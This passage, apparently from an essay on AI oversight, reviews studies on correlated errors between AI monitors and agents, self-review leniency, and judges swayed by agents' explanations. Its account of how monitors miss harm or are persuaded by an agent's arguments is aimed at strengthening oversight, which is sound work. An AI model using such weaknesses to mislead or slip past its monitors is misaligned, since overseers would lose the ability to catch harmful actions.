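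If either check can block an action, correlated errors have the advantage of blocking fewer harmless actions in total, because more of the wrong blocks fall on the same actions. Two checks that each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions together block 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only about 7.4% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

With three or more checks, the correlation between each pair isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checks each miss half of all harm, and the first two are independent. If the third misses exactly when the first two both miss or both catch the harm, all three miss 25% of harm. If it misses exactly when only one of the first two misses, no harm gets past all three. Every pair of checks is independent in both cases.

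Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 language models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Some of those questions may have had a wrong answer key, in which case correct answers would have been marked as failures.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

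An obvious precaution is to run the overseer on another company's model. It helps less than one might hope.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. They would have matched about 13% of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

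The same pattern appears in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which measures the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Subtracting it stops two good models from looking alike just because both are usually right. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, although the comparison included only pairs from different developers.

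Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model). An overseer with this bias would be too lenient towards an agent that resembles it. The study can't prove that similarity causes the leniency, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

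Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had several groups of models pick the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

The three judges in the last row come from different companies, yet their errors were at least as similar as those of the three Gemini models. Wrong labels could explain part of this, since they make up a larger share of the apparent errors when judges are this accurate. But on a second set of questions, where the same three judges were right only 71% of the time, their errors still had a correlation of 0.60.

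A leading model and a small open one had very different errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Putting these averages into the formula shows what the difference is worth to a leading judge that is wrong 8% of the time:

| Second judge | Wrong on its own | Both wrong | Only the second judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Small open model | 34% | 3.6% | 30% |

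The small model catches slightly more of the leading judge's errors but objects to 30% of all decisions when the leading judge was right. If it could block actions, it would overblock severely. In the actual votes, adding the small models to six leading ones gave 91.5% accuracy on the first set of questions, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. On the second set, the mixture was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

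Large panels don't solve the problem either. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, in one case by 84.2% to 77.7%.

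Choosing a model from a different family helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Chen found smaller gaps, 0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on another. If two checks each miss 10% of cases, switching to a different family would reduce the share that both miss from 5.8% to 4.1% with the largest of these gaps, and from 4.6% to 4.4% with the smallest.

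### Models that review their own work

Using the agent's own model as the overseer might seem the worst choice, but the evidence is more mixed than that.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), Tanveer had one model attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Three reviewers then checked the same solutions.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
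|---|---|---|
| Same model | 85% | 35% |
| Mid-sized model from another family | 56% | 2% |
| Weak model from a third family | 4% | 0% |

The same model was much harsher on its own answers than the other reviewers were, so familiarity doesn't always produce leniency. But it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the bell-curve model from earlier, the centres of its two curves would be about 1.45 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.2 for the mid-sized reviewer. After revising its rejected answers, it had 58 right using its own reviews and 64 using the mid-sized reviewer's, but that difference could be chance.

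The weak model's errors may well have been the most independent of the three, but it couldn't solve the problems and changed none of the final answers. The pilot was small, and its reviewers differed in ability as well as family. About 16% of the mid-sized model's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which would raise its misses and lower its wrong rejections.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more lenient when they rated their own actions in the conversation that produced them than in a new one, where the same action appeared as text from a user. In a new conversation, a working piece of code got a higher rating than a faulty one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model rated its code in a follow-up message and 89% when it did so in the same reply.

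Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to produce this effect, and the bias was much weaker for actions by other models or people. So a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples will probably overestimate how well it works.

Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy, but it may help only modestly. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the new session's lead over that wasn't statistically significant.

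AI products now review code they wrote on a large scale. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests in which one AI product wrote the code and the same or another AI product reviewed it. In 208,145 of them, the product that wrote the code gave at least one of the reviews.

| Reviewer | Comments per request, own product's code | Comments per request, other products' code |
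|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Three of the four products commented more on their own code, whereas leniency would predict fewer comments. This doesn't show that the reviews were better or stricter, because the changes may have been larger, most of the gap comes from a few requests with very many comments, and nobody checked whether the comments were correct. Two products can also run on the same model, and one product can use several models.

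The study therefore can't show whether a product overlooks the bugs it tends to write, and neither can OpenAI's figures on Codex's reviews of its own code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest a better test would be to plant known bugs and compare reviewers that use the same model, a related one and an unrelated one.

### Inspectors who used to do the job

A safety inspector who once ran a chemical plant knows which valves tend to fail and how people hide it. That background could also make the inspector less independent. If the industry has always treated small leaks as normal, the inspector may not see them as a problem. The inspector may also notice a violation and not report it, perhaps because the plant's managers are friends or future employers.

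A second inspector with a different background could notice problems the first one misses. Leniency needs other remedies, such as rules about who pays inspectors and where they may work next, because teaching lenient inspectors more about leaks would not make them stricter.

Industry experience can be worthwhile even if it makes an overseer somewhat lenient. If an outsider recognises 60% of serious violations and reports them all, while an insider recognises 90%, the insider will report more violations as long as they report over two-thirds of those they recognise.

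Counting reported violations is a poor way to tell which inspector is better. An agency's most experienced inspectors may look strict because it sends them to the worst plants, or lenient because they rightly ignore technical breaches that a newcomer would report. To compare inspectors fairly, the agency would need to assign them to plants at random and have somebody else recheck a sample.

People do seem to make more varied mistakes than models. On the three datasets that Kohli used, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and the comparable figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8. (The answer key was itself a majority of people's answers, which may affect the comparison.)

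People's errors may also differ from those of models. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the tester and auto mode both missed the dangerous command in 10.4% of sessions. Independent misses would have produced a figure of 9.5%, so the correlation was only about 0.09. This near-independence helped very little because the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands.

### Taking the agent's facts without its arguments

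An agent's explanation usually mixes facts with reasons to approve its proposed action. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how such reasons affect judges. They had 14 models judge 180 answers to questions about images, 96 of them wrong and 84 right. The judges saw the image and sometimes also read an explanation in favour of the answer.

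| What the judge read | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42% | 23% |
| Answer and a short justification | 30% | 13% |
| Answer and the reasoning that led to it | 29% | 12% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell the two apart. An overseer that blocks too much might therefore seem to improve when it starts reading the agent's explanations. Its designer could get much the same result by raising the threshold for blocking, without giving the agent a way to influence the decision.

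Plain justifications had about the same average effect as arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques, so an honest agent that clearly justifies a wrong answer may mislead an overseer as much as a manipulative one. The effect varied a lot between judges, and two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they read an explanation.

Facts from outside the agent are more useful to an overseer than the agent's own account. When Wu and colleagues gave their approver a list of what a command had changed, wrong blocks almost disappeared. The evidence for hiding the agent's messages is less direct, because auto mode's test also removed the tool results.

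Discarding everything the agent writes would be a mistake, though. In Luo and colleagues' study, code reviewers found more problems when they could read the agent's messages, partly because they could test its assumptions. An overseer may benefit from reading a claim if it can check it, but is probably better off not seeing the claim otherwise.

### Giving the overseer a different job or different knowledge

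OpenAI keeps its reviewer's job separate from finishing the task. Trębacz and colleagues say this also makes the reviewer's decisions easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. That is sensible, but they don't report a comparison with a reviewer that also has to finish the task. A direct test would give the same model the same text, once with instructions only to review and once with instructions to finish the task as well, and count how often it blocks safe actions and allows unsafe ones.

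An overseer responsible only for safety could also overblock more, because it loses nothing from a wrong block. It should consider the task's value but shouldn't gain from the task's completion.

In one simulated maze, training the overseer's representation separately roughly halved the wrong blocks at the same miss rate. When the overseer and agent share parts, an error in a shared part can affect both. This could happen in SEditor, where the editor relies on the same estimate of task value as the agent. An overseer that shares parts with the agent can still be useful, however, as a probe that reads a chatbot's own activations caught attacks that a separate classifier missed.

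Another option is to use two overseers that know different things. Zanolini (2026) tested approval rules on supplier payments in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. Requiring approvals based on at least two separate records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4%. The two rules were equally safe.

For the branch cleanup, one overseer could judge whether a deletion is permanent, and another, who knows the project, could judge whether anybody needs the branch. If either could block alone, the first would stop the permanent deletion of a branch that nobody needs. It makes more sense to block only if the deletion is permanent and somebody may need the branch.

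However, harm now gets through if either overseer overlooks it. If each independently overlooks 5% of harmful deletions, the pair misses nearly 10%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would more often overlook the same deletions, and the pair would miss about 7.4%.
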